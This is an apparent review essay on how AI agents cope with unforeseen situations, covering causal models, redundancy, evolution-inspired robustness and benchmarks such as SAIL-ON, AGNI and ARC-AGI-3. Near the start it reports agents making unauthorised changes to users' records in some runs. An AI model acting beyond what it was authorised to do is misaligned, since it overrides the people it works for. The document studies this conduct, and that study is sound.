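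Side effects were about twice as common when the tasks involved linked items, such as a recurring meeting or records in several programs. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each completed about 88 per cent of the tasks, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5 per cent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 per cent. Newer models may do better. The test measured whether changes were authorised, not whether they were harmful, and some of the unauthorised changes may have been welcome.

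These tasks resemble the trolley example rather than the noise example, because the agent could see the emails and records it changed, and a log recorded every change. The results therefore show that agents cause side effects even when all the relevant information is available, but the results provide little evidence about damage that no log records.

Training agents to ask questions has had mixed results. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained versions of an agent learned to ask which contact the user meant. The paper cites earlier work that attributes such failures to training on text prediction, which teaches language models to fill in missing details. Trinh and colleagues rewarded their model directly for asking useful questions, and it did learn to ask better ones.

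Designers can also restrict what an agent can do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes two such systems. Progent, from 2025, gives each use of a tool only the permissions it needs, and POLAR, from 2026, blocks actions that are hard to reverse. An agent without permission to edit internal records can't add a comment to one, whether or not it realises that the comment would be unwelcome. But permissions apply only to actions that somebody thought to restrict, and an email the agent was allowed to send can still do damage.

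## Which kinds of knowledge and design hold up in unforeseen situations?

Researchers have also looked for kinds of knowledge and design that remain useful when nobody has foreseen the danger. The main candidates are knowledge of causes, several ways to do the same thing, and a varied population in which some members survive a surprise.

### Causes and correlations

Suppose the hospital robot has a camera but can't see water. The cleaner mops the corridor one evening in ten and puts out a yellow sign each time. According to the robot's records, it slips on 20 per cent of trips when the sign is out and never slips otherwise, so it starts avoiding the corridor whenever it sees the sign. Then the hospital starts leaving the sign out permanently.

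| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of slipping when the sign is out | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of slipping when the floor is wet | 20% | 20% |

The robot now takes a detour every evening, although the floor is dry nine times out of ten. A robot that knew mopping wets the floor and water makes wheels slip would still be right about both.

Acting on the correlation could be worse. Before the change, the floor was always dry when there was no sign, so the robot might remove the sign to make the corridor safe. A causal model avoids this mistake by distinguishing between observing something and causing it. On evenings without a sign, the probability of a wet floor is P(wet | no sign) = 0. If someone removes the sign, the probability is P(wet | do(no sign)) = 0.1, because the floor is still mopped one evening in ten. The "do" marks an intervention, in which someone sets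 a variable directly.

A causal Bayesian network has arrows and probability tables like those in the farming agent's decision network. To predict the effect of an intervention, the agent replaces the table for the variable it sets and keeps the others. Here it replaces the table for the sign and keeps those for mopping, wetness and slipping.

Dietterich recommends causal models for open worlds because they can still make correct predictions in new situations, as long as the causal variables are the same. Causal models also tend to be more compact than models of correlations and can be easier to learn.

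### Moving a result to a new place

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) studied when a causal effect measured by experiment in one setting also holds in another, where researchers can only observe. They call this transportability. Nothing transfers to an arbitrary environment, so researchers have to state what the two settings have in common. They do this with a selection diagram, a causal diagram that marks each place where the settings may differ. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that it works the same way in both settings.

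Suppose a trial in hospital A shows that rubber wheels prevent 3 slips per 1,000 crossings on lino and none on carpet. Half of A's crossings are on lino, so the average is 1.5. In hospital B, 90 per cent are on lino. If the mix of floors is the only relevant difference, rubber wheels should prevent

3 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 2.7 slips per 1,000 crossings at B

*Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* distinguishes this kind of recalibration from cases where a result transfers unchanged, as it would if the hospitals differed only in wall colour. Reweighting the floors will not correct for the difference if hospital B uses a wax that changes how well rubber grips.

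*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives a general test, based on a set of algebraic rules, for whether a causal effect is transportable from one setting to another. It is transportable if and only if researchers can use the rules to rewrite it so that the differences between the settings appear only in quantities they can learn without an experiment.

Unknown unknowns make the assumptions hard to check. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* describes a model that predicts heart disease from smoking and statin use. Its predictions remain valid in a population with fewer smokers and fewer statin prescriptions, provided no other cause of heart disease differs between the populations. An unlisted cause, like the floor wax, could differ without anyone noticing.

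Writing the assumptions down may still help people find such causes. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to keep their assumptions private, because an explicit assumption makes readers think of ways it could fail. That is a good reason for an agent's designers to publish the diagram, since a reviewer who sees no marker on "grip" can ask whether both hospitals use the same wax.

### What a robust agent must have learned

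*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent needs some causal knowledge to cope with a wide enough range of changed conditions.

In their theorem, the environment is a causal Bayesian network, and the agent makes a decision whose value depends on some of the variables. A shift is an intervention on one or more variables (such as fixing a value, moving an object or adding noise) or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred and chooses a policy for it. If its regret is at most δ under every shift, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its reward. The model's errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and are zero if the agent always chooses optimally.

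The proof uses the agent's decisions to measure its implicit probabilities. Suppose an observer wants to find p, the robot's implicit probability that mopping leaves the floor wet, but can see only which route the robot chooses. The corridor is 2 points better than the ramp when the floor is dry and 3 points worse when it is wet.

1. The observer tells the robot that someone has mopped. The corridor's expected advantage is 2(1 − p) − 3p = 2 − 5p. The robot takes the ramp, so p must be at least 0.4.
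2. The observer tells the robot that someone has dried the floor. The corridor's advantage is now 2, so the robot takes it.
3. The observer describes a gamble in which someone mops with probability q and otherwise dries the floor. The corridor's advantage is q(2 − 5p) + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − 5pq.
4. The observer raises q from zero until the robot switches to the ramp. At that point the advantage is zero, so p = 2/(5q).

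If the robot switches at q = 0.5, p is 0.8. If its regret can reach 0.1 points, it may switch anywhere between 0.475 and 0.525, so the observer can tell only that p is between about 0.76 and 0.84. A similar test with mopping ruled out gives a second probability, and any difference between the two shows that mopping affects wetness. In larger networks, the proof works backwards from the reward, one variable at a time.

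Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies for these shifts. Their main theorem has exceptions only in environments with finely tuned probabilities. It assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, and that the agent's decision doesn't change the variables that determine its reward. The second assumption fits a forecaster better than a robot that pushes trolleys, but *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment.

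The main limitation for unknown unknowns is that Richens and Everitt only consider shifts that intervene on variables already in the model of the environment, and exclude shifts that change the set of variables. A robot could have low regret under every shift in mopping, signs and wetness, and still fail when builders lay a plastic sheet for the first time. But the theorem does imply that if wetness affects the best route and the robot knows nothing about wetness, it can't have low regret under every shift in wetness.

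Knowing which shift has occurred is also a big advantage. A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to work this out from their senses. Richens and Everitt point out that the advantage only makes the task easier, so an agent without it needs at least as much causal knowledge. Their argument defends the theorem but doesn't help an agent detect a shift. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), the agent tracks probabilities for both its current state and which shift has occurred, which presumably still requires a list of possible shifts.

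The post also objects to the phrase "world model". An observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but that doesn't mean the agent contains such a model as a separate part and consults it.

A related theorem concerns agents that carry out long tasks in one unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent's policy determines the environment's transition probabilities if the agent can achieve enough goals made up of several sub-goals. If it can handle up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error for a transition with probability P is at most

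√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an optimal agent with an n of 51, the error is at most 0.1 for a transition with a probability of one half. For a transition with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the limit is about 0.006, or six times the probability, so the agent may know very little about rare events. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover irreversible errors.

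*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) points out that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of things that don't matter to their task. Those things can start to matter when something unforeseen happens.

Richens and Everitt note that an agent generally can't tell from observations alone which of two correlated variables causes the other, so it also needs interventions or further assumptions. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared learned models with and without a causal graph. The graph gave no direct benefit when the models could observe everything, but the correct graph limited errors when they could observe only part of the environment, and it helped when the layout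 changed. Learning causes from correlated, low-level sensors with few interventions was intractable in practice.

### Several methods for the same job

Since any model may be wrong, an alternative is useful. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, observed that people usually know several ways to do something, so they can try another if one fails. Dietterich illustrates the idea with SATzilla, a program for satisfiability problems, which involve determining whether a formula's variables can each be set to "true" or "false" so that the whole formula is true. Many programs, called solvers, can search for such settings, but one solver may fail on a formula that another handles quickly.

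SATzilla combines several solvers:

1. It runs one solver for 5 seconds, which typically solves 40 to 45 per cent of the problems.
2. It runs a different kind of solver for 2 seconds, which solves another 5 to 14 per cent.
3. If both fail, it calculates 48 features of the problem, such as the number of variables.
4. A trained classifier uses these features to choose one of seven solvers for the remaining time.

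On a benchmark of 1,490 hard problems, with a limit of 20 minutes each, SATzilla solved 92 per cent and the best single solver solved 80 per cent. SATzilla left about 120 problems unsolved, compared with about 300 for the best single solver.

A solver can check its own solutions, which makes solvers easy to combine. For example, if a solver proposes that A and C are true in the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)", it can substitute those values and confirm that both parts hold. Most learned systems have no such test. If an image classifier labels a linen trolley as a bed, the label contains no sign of the error.

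Suppose three methods each give the right answer 80 per cent of the time and fail independently. A system that can recognise a right answer fails only if all three methods fail, which happens 0.8 per cent of the time. A system that must take a majority vote on a yes-or-no question fails 10.4 per cent of the time.

Failures caused by unknown unknowns are often correlated. Three route planners that lack a variable for water will all recommend the wet corridor. In SATzilla's closed world, the formula contains everything relevant to the answer, and a failed attempt uses up only time. The hospital robot can confirm that it has delivered the medicine, but this check doesn't cover side effects, and the robot can't try another method after falling down the stairs. Redundancy should help most when the methods use different information and the agent can recover from a failure.

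Dietterich recommends a similar variety in how AI systems understand things, following Minsky's remark that you don't really understand something if you understand it in only one way. One of Minsky's examples is a toy arch. It can be defined by its structure, as two upright blocks with a third resting across them, or by its function, as something that makes a child change hands when pushing a toy car through it. An oddly shaped arch may not fit the structural definition but still fit the functional one.

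The hospital robot could likewise judge a floor by its shine, by how well its wheels grip, and by whether a cleaner has just passed. If these signs conflicted, it could slow down before anyone knew why. Dietterich complained in 2017 that virtually all AI systems understood things in only one way, citing a program that wrote "sitting" in a caption because people often use the word when describing cats and chairs. Current models encode far more knowledge about cats and chairs, but a system can still have only one way of detecting a particular hazard.

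### Lessons from evolution

Living things also have spare parts and alternative methods. Dietterich notes that many organisms have several chemical pathways for making an essential molecule. Lehman and colleagues focus more on how evolution produces organisms that can survive conditions their ancestors never met. For example, zebra mussels from Europe reached the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. They spread rapidly, outcompeted native species and clogged water intake pipes.

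Lehman and colleagues attribute evolution's robustness to four mechanisms:

- **Persistence.** Lineages that can't cope with new conditions die out, and there is no time limit after which failure stops counting.
- **Diversification.** Evolution keeps producing different ways of living, each of which is in effect a bet on the future.
- **Mutual surprise.** When one species adapts, it creates new conditions for others, as tall trees did for giraffes.
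- **An open-ended search.** Evolution can change any part of an organism, including how it learns.

They call this approach "diversify-and-filter", and see it in science and market competition too. Most machine learning uses "anticipate-and-train" instead. Developers collect a wide range of problems, add variations they think might arise, train a single policy on all of them and deploy it. The policy's success on any other problem depends on how well it generalises.

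Some of evolution's solutions are very simple. Toads try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones, and mice fear open spaces. Neither rule requires the animal to identify a particular predator, so both can work against a new one. They also cause many false alarms, but for a mouse an unnecessary retreat is much less serious than fleeing too late.

### Can designers afford the losses?

The zebra mussel is a selective example, because a species that arrived in a ballast tank and soon died would probably have gone unnoticed. Long survival in the past also doesn't guarantee survival in the future. As Lehman and colleagues acknowledge, trilobites lasted for over 200 million years before they became extinct.

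Survivors may also just be lucky. If 1,024 robots have different policies and each surprise destroys a random half of them, one robot will be left after ten surprises, and it will have an even chance of surviving the next. Filtering helps only if the traits that protected an agent from past surprises also protect it from future ones. Suppose instead that 500 cautious robots each have a 90 per cent chance of surviving any surprise, and 500 reckless ones each have a 50 per cent chance. After five surprises, about 295 cautious robots and 16 reckless ones will remain, so 95 per cent of the survivors will be cautious.

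But the hospital will have lost about 690 robots. A species can survive such losses, but a single deployed agent has no population to replace it, and patients may not be able to wait for their medicine while designers find out which policies work.

Using different policies across a fleet of robots can reduce the risk that they all fail at once. Suppose a hospital has 100 robots that share one policy, and on 1 per cent of nights a surprise stops them all. The average loss is one robot a night. If the hospital instead uses ten policies, with ten robots on each, and each policy fails independently on 1 per cent of nights, the average loss is the same. The whole fleet will almost never stop together, but some robots will stop on nearly one night in ten. The hospital must also test and maintain ten policies instead of one.

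### Turning selection into a training method

Designers can avoid most real-world losses by filtering agents in simulation. Lehman and colleagues suggest using a method such as SMERL to find many different solutions to ordinary training tasks, then discarding those that fail on unusual test cases, which people or language models could write. For the hospital robot, this might mean training 100 policies that all deliver medicine well in normal conditions, then testing them with floods, fire drills and blocked doors. Because the policies haven't trained on these cases, passing is better evidence of general robustness than it would be if they had. However, repeated filtering on the same tests could favour policies that happen to suit them.

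The tests also contain only surprises that a person or a language model has thought of. Agents could instead surprise each other, as in artificial life, where simulated creatures compete and evolve in a shared world and each creature's adaptations can create problems for the rest. Lehman and colleagues consider the field neglected, but acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to build a simulated world that keeps producing novelty as life on Earth has. Creatures that evolved in such a world might still not be useful for practical tasks. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms are not a substitute, because they usually search for the best solution to a fixed problem, and their populations soon become alike.

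Open-ended training tries to produce continual novelty in a more practical setting. The POET algorithm, for example, keeps creating new problems for itself to solve. In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues reported that such methods had helped agents generalise in particular tasks, but not to new kinds of variation. They knew of no work that had used open-endedness to tackle unknown unknowns directly. Artificial-life populations had adapted to sudden changes, but the researchers knew of no tests of whether this made them more generally robust to unforeseen situations.

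They also propose training language models on data in the order people produced it. Developers could then test competing models on new cultural developments as they appear in the data, and keep the ones that cope best. A hospital could similarly train many policies on its incident records from 2015 and filter them on the events of each following year. The surprises would be real events rather than ones a designer imagined. The developers would already know what had happened, though, and would have to avoid building that knowledge into the policies.

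## How is the ability to handle the unforeseen tested, and how do current agents perform?

Testers can try the hospital robot only on surprises they have thought of, but Holder and colleagues observe that true open-world tasks are those nobody has considered yet, even in simulation. Testers can partly address this problem by keeping their surprises secret from the people who build the agent.

The people who build an AI system have often also been the ones who test it. Cohen's *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, a University of Southern California news article, quotes the computer scientist Mayank Kejriwal on "benchmark overfitting", in which developers who know a test design their system to suit it, sometimes without realising. Kejriwal wants AI testing to work more like a clinical trial, with one team building the system and another choosing the tests in secret. In the article's example,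 the testers send a chicken across a city street in front of a self-driving car whose training may have covered squirrels but no walking birds.

Xu (2024), in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, argues that even a partly open world may end up measuring skill at particular problems, and that only a fully open one can measure intelligence. That may be right, but it is hard to see how anyone could build a fully open test on purpose.

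### Hiding the surprise from the developers

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried separating builders from testers on a large scale in SAIL-ON, which ran from 2019 to 2023. Ten teams built agents and six other teams evaluated them, with a firewall between the two groups. Each agent also had to work in several domains, which made it harder to tailor an agent to any one of them. Some domains were interactive, including Angry Birds, Monopoly, Minecraft, the shooting game ViZDoom and balancing a pole on a cart. In others, the agent had to recognise images or human activities.

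By the end of the programme, every agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three domains, as well as in a separate military one. Holder and colleagues illustrate the types with chess:

| Type of novelty | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
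| Interactions | Capturing a piece also removes one of the agent's own |
| Environment | Every three turns, all the pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Not all of these would be unknown unknowns. A chess program that contains the rules can already represent a new opening, since the opening consists of legal moves, but it cannot represent a captured bishop returning to the board.

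A trial starts with ordinary games, and at some point the testers introduce a novelty without announcing it. A conventional agent, with no special method for handling novelty, goes through the same trial for comparison. The testers then score detection and recovery separately. For detection, they count the trials in which the agent raised an alarm only after the change, the number of games it needed to do so, and the trials with a false alarm. For recovery, they use two ratios:

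reaction = (new agent's performance after the change) / (conventional agent's performance before it)

improvement = (new agent's performance after the change) / (both agents' performance after it, added together)

Suppose a conventional hospital robot delivers 90 per cent of medicines on time until the cleaners change the floor wax, and 48 per cent afterwards. A new robot manages 72 per cent on the new wax. Its reaction score is 72/90 = 0.8, so it achieves most of the conventional robot's performance before the change. Its improvement score is 72/(72 + 48) = 0.6, where 0.5 would mean it did no better than the conventional robot on the new wax. The testers also calculate improvement separately for the first and last tenths of the games after the change, to distinguish an agent that copes immediately from one that learns to cope.

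The most surprising lesson Holder and colleagues draw from the results is that recovery did not depend directly on accurate detection. Some agents performed almost as well after a novelty because their methods never relied on the details that had changed. Holder and colleagues also found no clear way to predict how difficult a novelty would be, partly because the difficulty depends on the agent. Keeping the tests hidden makes the results hard for outside reviewers to verify.

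*Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, 2024) sets out a popular way of grading agents, based on three forms of open-world learning. A weak system can detect an unexpected event, a semi-strong one can also characterise it, and a strong one can also adapt to it in real time. For the hospital robot, that would mean noticing that something is wrong, working out that the floor is slippery, and slowing down before it falls. But a robot that always moves slowly would pass the last test without passing the other two, and in SAIL-ON, characterising a novelty did little to help agents adapt. All three abilities are useful, but an agent need not acquire them in that order.

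Kejriwal and colleagues also want systems to be "antifragile", meaning they get better at handling adverse events by experiencing them, as an immune system does. To test this, an evaluator would have to surprise the same agent repeatedly and check whether it handled the later surprises better.

### Strategies that never change

Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, tested how well an agent can cope with unnoticed changes by following a fixed strategy. They took 30 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and changed the game's payoffs in 20 ways, while the strategies carried on as before. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the original version, each player gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets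 nothing.

A player that always cooperates and one that always defects each had an average score that ranged from about 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the change. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, was much more consistent, as were its variants. For 27 of the 30 strategies, the change in performance was statistically significant at the 99 per cent level.

The size of the effect also depended on the novelty. Multiplying every payoff by 100 changed nothing. When the new payoffs always gave both players the same amount, every strategy scored exactly one half. When a lone cooperator earned more than a lone defector, the more cooperative strategies did best.

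Tit-for-tat's consistency is less impressive than it looks. Because it copies its opponent, the opponent can defect alone in at most one more round than tit-for-tat does, so the two players finish almost level whatever the payoffs are. The study's scores are also relative. The two players' scores in a match always add up to one, so a change that hurt everybody equally would not affect them.

The same study tested ten poker strategies under five rule changes, such as swapping the players' hands before the showdown. A strategy that chose actions at random had the highest average score. The researchers point out that rule changes can hardly disrupt a strategy that has no pattern. But one of the more elaborate strategies ended up with only 24 per cent of the money against the random one under the normal rules, so the random strategy's opponents were probably weak.

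### How long does adapting take?

An agent that changes its strategy needs time to do so. In *NovelGym*, Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) built a small grid world where an agent gathers materials and makes a pogo stick. They trained an agent until it succeeded reliably, introduced a novelty, let the agent adapt, and tested it again. They measured its success rate before the novelty, the immediate drop, the time it took to adapt, its final success rate, and the change in how quickly it finished the task.

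They compared agents that combine planning with learning and agents that only learn. The table shows how many steps the version of each without an added curiosity reward needed to adapt:

| Novelty | Planning and learning | Learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Trees can be cut only with an axe | 68,000 | 114,000 |
| The trader deals only from one square away | 96,000 | 351,000 |
| A fence surrounds the trees | 66,000 | 702,000 |
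| The crafting table is on fire | 252,000 | 127,000 |

Every agent eventually regained a success rate of at least 92 per cent. Knowing how to plan usually saved a great deal of time, but not when the agents had to put out a fire with a bucket of water. Goel and colleagues note that a real robot would seldom get so many attempts.

A fifth novelty was a chest containing everything needed to make the pogo stick. The planning agents did not notice it, because they look for changes only when an action fails, and their old plan still worked. The learning agents could discover it, but they became only about three steps faster on average. Tests that measure only drops in performance would miss opportunities like this one.

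### What does a clean record prove?

Testing an agent with invented surprises can show how it responds to them, but not how often it will meet surprises in use. Records of its ordinary work provide some evidence of how often that will happen, even for hazards nobody has thought of.

Suppose the hospital robot has made 10,000 trips without a failure. If the trips are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of this record is (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003. A higher failure rate would make the record less likely, so with 95 per cent confidence the rate is below about 0.03 per cent, or 1 in 3,300 trips. For n trips without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

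The bound doesn't require a list of causes, because a slip counts as a failure whether or not anyone knows about the water. But establishing a very low failure rate takes a very long record. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the robot would need about 3 million trips without a failure, which would take 82 years at 100 trips a day. Even if all of the Uber test cars' roughly 50,000 trips along the Tempe route had been free of failures, they would have shown only that the rate was below about 1 in 17,000.

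A second method, Good-Turing estimation, estimates how often something new will turn up. It is named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose the staff record one kind of event for each trip, such as a parked bed, a fire drill or nothing unusual, and that 25 kinds appear exactly once in the 10,000 trips. Then the chance that the next trip will bring a kind they have never seen is about

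25 / 10,000 = 0.25 per cent

The estimate works by treating one of the 10,000 trips, picked at random, as if it came last. That trip would have brought something new only if no other trip had the same kind of event, which is true of 25 trips. The next real trip is in nearly the same position, so the robot should expect a new kind of event about once in 400 trips, or every four days at 100 trips a day. The estimate doesn't indicate whether the event will be harmful. It also depends on what the staff can tell apart, so if their log doesn't separate wet floors from dry ones, the first wet floor won't count as new.

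Both calculations fail if the world changes. The hospital might open a new wing, or the designers might update the robot's software, and the old trips would then be evidence about a different situation. The calculations also fail if the trips aren't independent. At 100 trips a day, 10,000 trips cover only 100 days. For a flood that would stop every trip on the same day, the record provides only 100 observations, and the bound becomes about 3 per cent a day. Waymo's good record in smaller power cuts was weak evidence about the one in San Francisco for a similar reason.

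### When a working strategy stops working

Most recent tests concern agents built on language models. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that control a computer by typing commands into a terminal. Such an agent may save a file in a folder, assuming it has permission to write there. The researchers then make the folder read-only without telling the agent what has changed. The task and the grading stay the same, and a solution still exists.

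Their system, AGNI, creates these changes automatically. GPT-5.5 first attempts a task several times, and an analysis of those attempts lists the assumptions that the successful ones relied on. AGNI then breaks one of these assumptions and writes a new reference solution. It keeps the altered task only if the old reference solution fails, the new one works, and GPT-5.5 can succeed without being told about the change. It also checks that GPT-5.5 dealt with the change in its successful attempts and did not cheat.

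This is a clever way to find surprises, because the agent's own behaviour determines what counts as one. But the original difficulty remains, since AGNI can break only assumptions that GPT-5.5 identifies, and it discards any change that GPT-5.5 never overcomes.

The study used 345 pairs of original and altered tasks from three collections. The table shows how often seven models succeeded on a single attempt in two of them, as percentages:

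| Model | Endless Terminals: original | Endless Terminals: altered | Terminal-Bench 2: original | Terminal-Bench 2: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 16.6 |
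| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 6.9 |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.5's failure rate rose from 3 to 25.5 per cent. Success on the original tasks also did not reliably predict success on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 percentage points on the original tasks but lost to it by 12 on the altered ones.

Agents sometimes noticed a change but failed to diagnose it or adapt to it. On the altered Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was different in about 80 per cent of attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5 per cent of attempts and revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent, compared with 55.3 and 47.1 per cent for Grok-4.20. Weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed. More reasoning between actions helped some models but not all. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's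 success rate on the altered tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent, while Kimi-2.6 did best with a medium amount.

The apparent conflict with SAIL-ON's finding that characterising a novelty hardly helps may come from a difference in the tasks. SAIL-ON's agents had to assign a novelty to one of eight types, whereas the terminal agents had to find out what was stopping them. A type such as "objects" is too general for an agent to act on, unlike the fact that a folder is read-only. The terminal result is also a correlation, and a more capable model would probably be better at both diagnosis and repair.

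When the researchers described the change in the instructions, without any advice on how to handle it, the models regained an average of 72 per cent of the performance they had lost. So the models could usually deal with the problem once they were told what it was.

AGNI selects changes that break a known solution, so the size of the drop does not measure how often ordinary software changes will make an agent fail. The newest model in the study is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models, so the gap may well be smaller now.

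### Games without instructions

The improvement since GPT-5.5 is clearest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. An agent sees a coloured grid and can take certain actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. It has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan. Later levels can add new objects and rules. The score depends partly on how many actions the agent uses compared with people playing the game for the first time. About 500 members of the public took part in the tests that set this human standard.

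When the benchmark came out, ARC Prize (2026) reported that humans scored 100 per cent and the best AI systems 0.26 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores of 97.72 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100 per cent for GPT-6.2. Smaller and cheaper models were still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, scored 2.82 per cent in October.

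Part of the increase comes from a change in the test conditions. A language model plays through a harness, which is software that passes it observations and carries out its actions. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. Another harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, using features that its provider offers to all customers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the other.

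TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 per cent, and that is still a very large improvement in about two months. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings but rules out any harness built for the benchmark.

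With the second harness and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this respect, even after machines could finish the games.

The games are open because the agent starts without their rules. But ARC Prize acknowledges that they are deterministic, with closed-ended rules and goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. An agent in an unfamiliar game can also tell that it doesn't know the rules, which gives it a good reason to explore. In ordinary computer tasks, such as the terminal tasks, nothing warns the agent about unknown unknowns, so it may never question its assumptions. Mistakes in a game also only use up actions, so a high score isn't evidence that an agent would explore a hospital safely.

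### A program as a world model

OPINE-World shows in detail how an agent can build a model of such a game from nothing. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, have a language model write its theory of the game as a Python program, which the system then tests against everything that has happened so far. It works in a loop:

1. **Describing the scene.** One part of the program converts the picture into a list of objects with types, properties and relations.
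2. **Recording guesses.** The agent writes down ideas in plain English that are too vague to program yet, such as "this colour may matter". It also counts what each action has done to each type of object.
3. **Checking the program.** The system replays every past step. If the program predicts even one of them wrongly, the language model gets the failure as a counterexample and rewrites the program.
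4. **Acting.** The agent uses the program to search for a series of actions that should win. If it finds none, it experiments with the actions whose effects it understands least. If a plan goes wrong, it stops, collects a few more examples and repairs the program.

The counts help the agent discover missing variables. In one game, clicking on a tile changes its colour, but on a later level it also changes the tile above. Suppose the agent has clicked ten times, and the second tile changed on four of them. The game is deterministic, so these mixed results, like contradictory advice from an expert, mean that a variable is missing. The agent gives each group of similar observations a priority for further experiments:

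priority = 1 − (count of the commonest result) / (1 + number of observations)

Here the priority is 1 − 6/11, or about 0.45. If the agent finds a property that separates the six clicks from the other four, the two new groups have priorities of only 1 − 6/7, or about 0.14, and 1 − 4/5, or 0.20. A single observation gives a priority of 0.5, so the agent also has a reason to repeat things it has tried only once.

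On the 25 public games, OPINE-World raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 1.5 to 78.4 per cent and that of GPT-5.5 from 0.5 to 84.3 per cent. These scores are not directly comparable with those above, which come from games that ARC Prize keeps private. Without the counts and priorities, OPINE-World with Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58.2 per cent and finished 12 games instead of 20.

In nine games where the full and reduced versions of the system got different results, the full version found 920 distinct effects and the reduced version only 449. Both modelled nearly all the effects they found. The reduced version failed mainly because it kept repeating familiar actions and never came across the rule it needed.

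The hospital robot couldn't use this method unchanged. It slips on only some of its trips across a wet floor, so mixed results don't necessarily mean a variable is missing. A program that had to reproduce every past trip exactly would treat chance slips as predictable. Courtis and colleagues accept that the method would need significant extensions to handle random or continuous environments. They also note that a program can match the entire record and still be wrong about objects the agent has never visited.

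Newer models do some of this without a special system. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, these included a route finder, a model of the patrols and a program that compared its predictions with what happened.

### Does pretraining remove unknown unknowns or hide them?

On one reading of the evidence, pretraining language models on an enormous range of text turns many unknown unknowns into knowns. Nobody has to add a variable for water to a model trained on thousands of accounts of people slipping on wet floors. The games that ARC Prize uses for its ARC-AGI-3 scores are not public, so the results suggest that the best models have also acquired a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules, at least in small and orderly worlds. Such an ability should help an agent that survives its first encounter with something new, even in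 the qualitatively unknown future that concerns Lehman and colleagues.

The other interpretation is that pretraining leaves an agent's assumptions in place but makes them harder to see, because a language model has no list of variables for an engineer to read. To identify GPT-5.5's assumptions, Singh and colleagues had to observe it working and have a model analyse the record.

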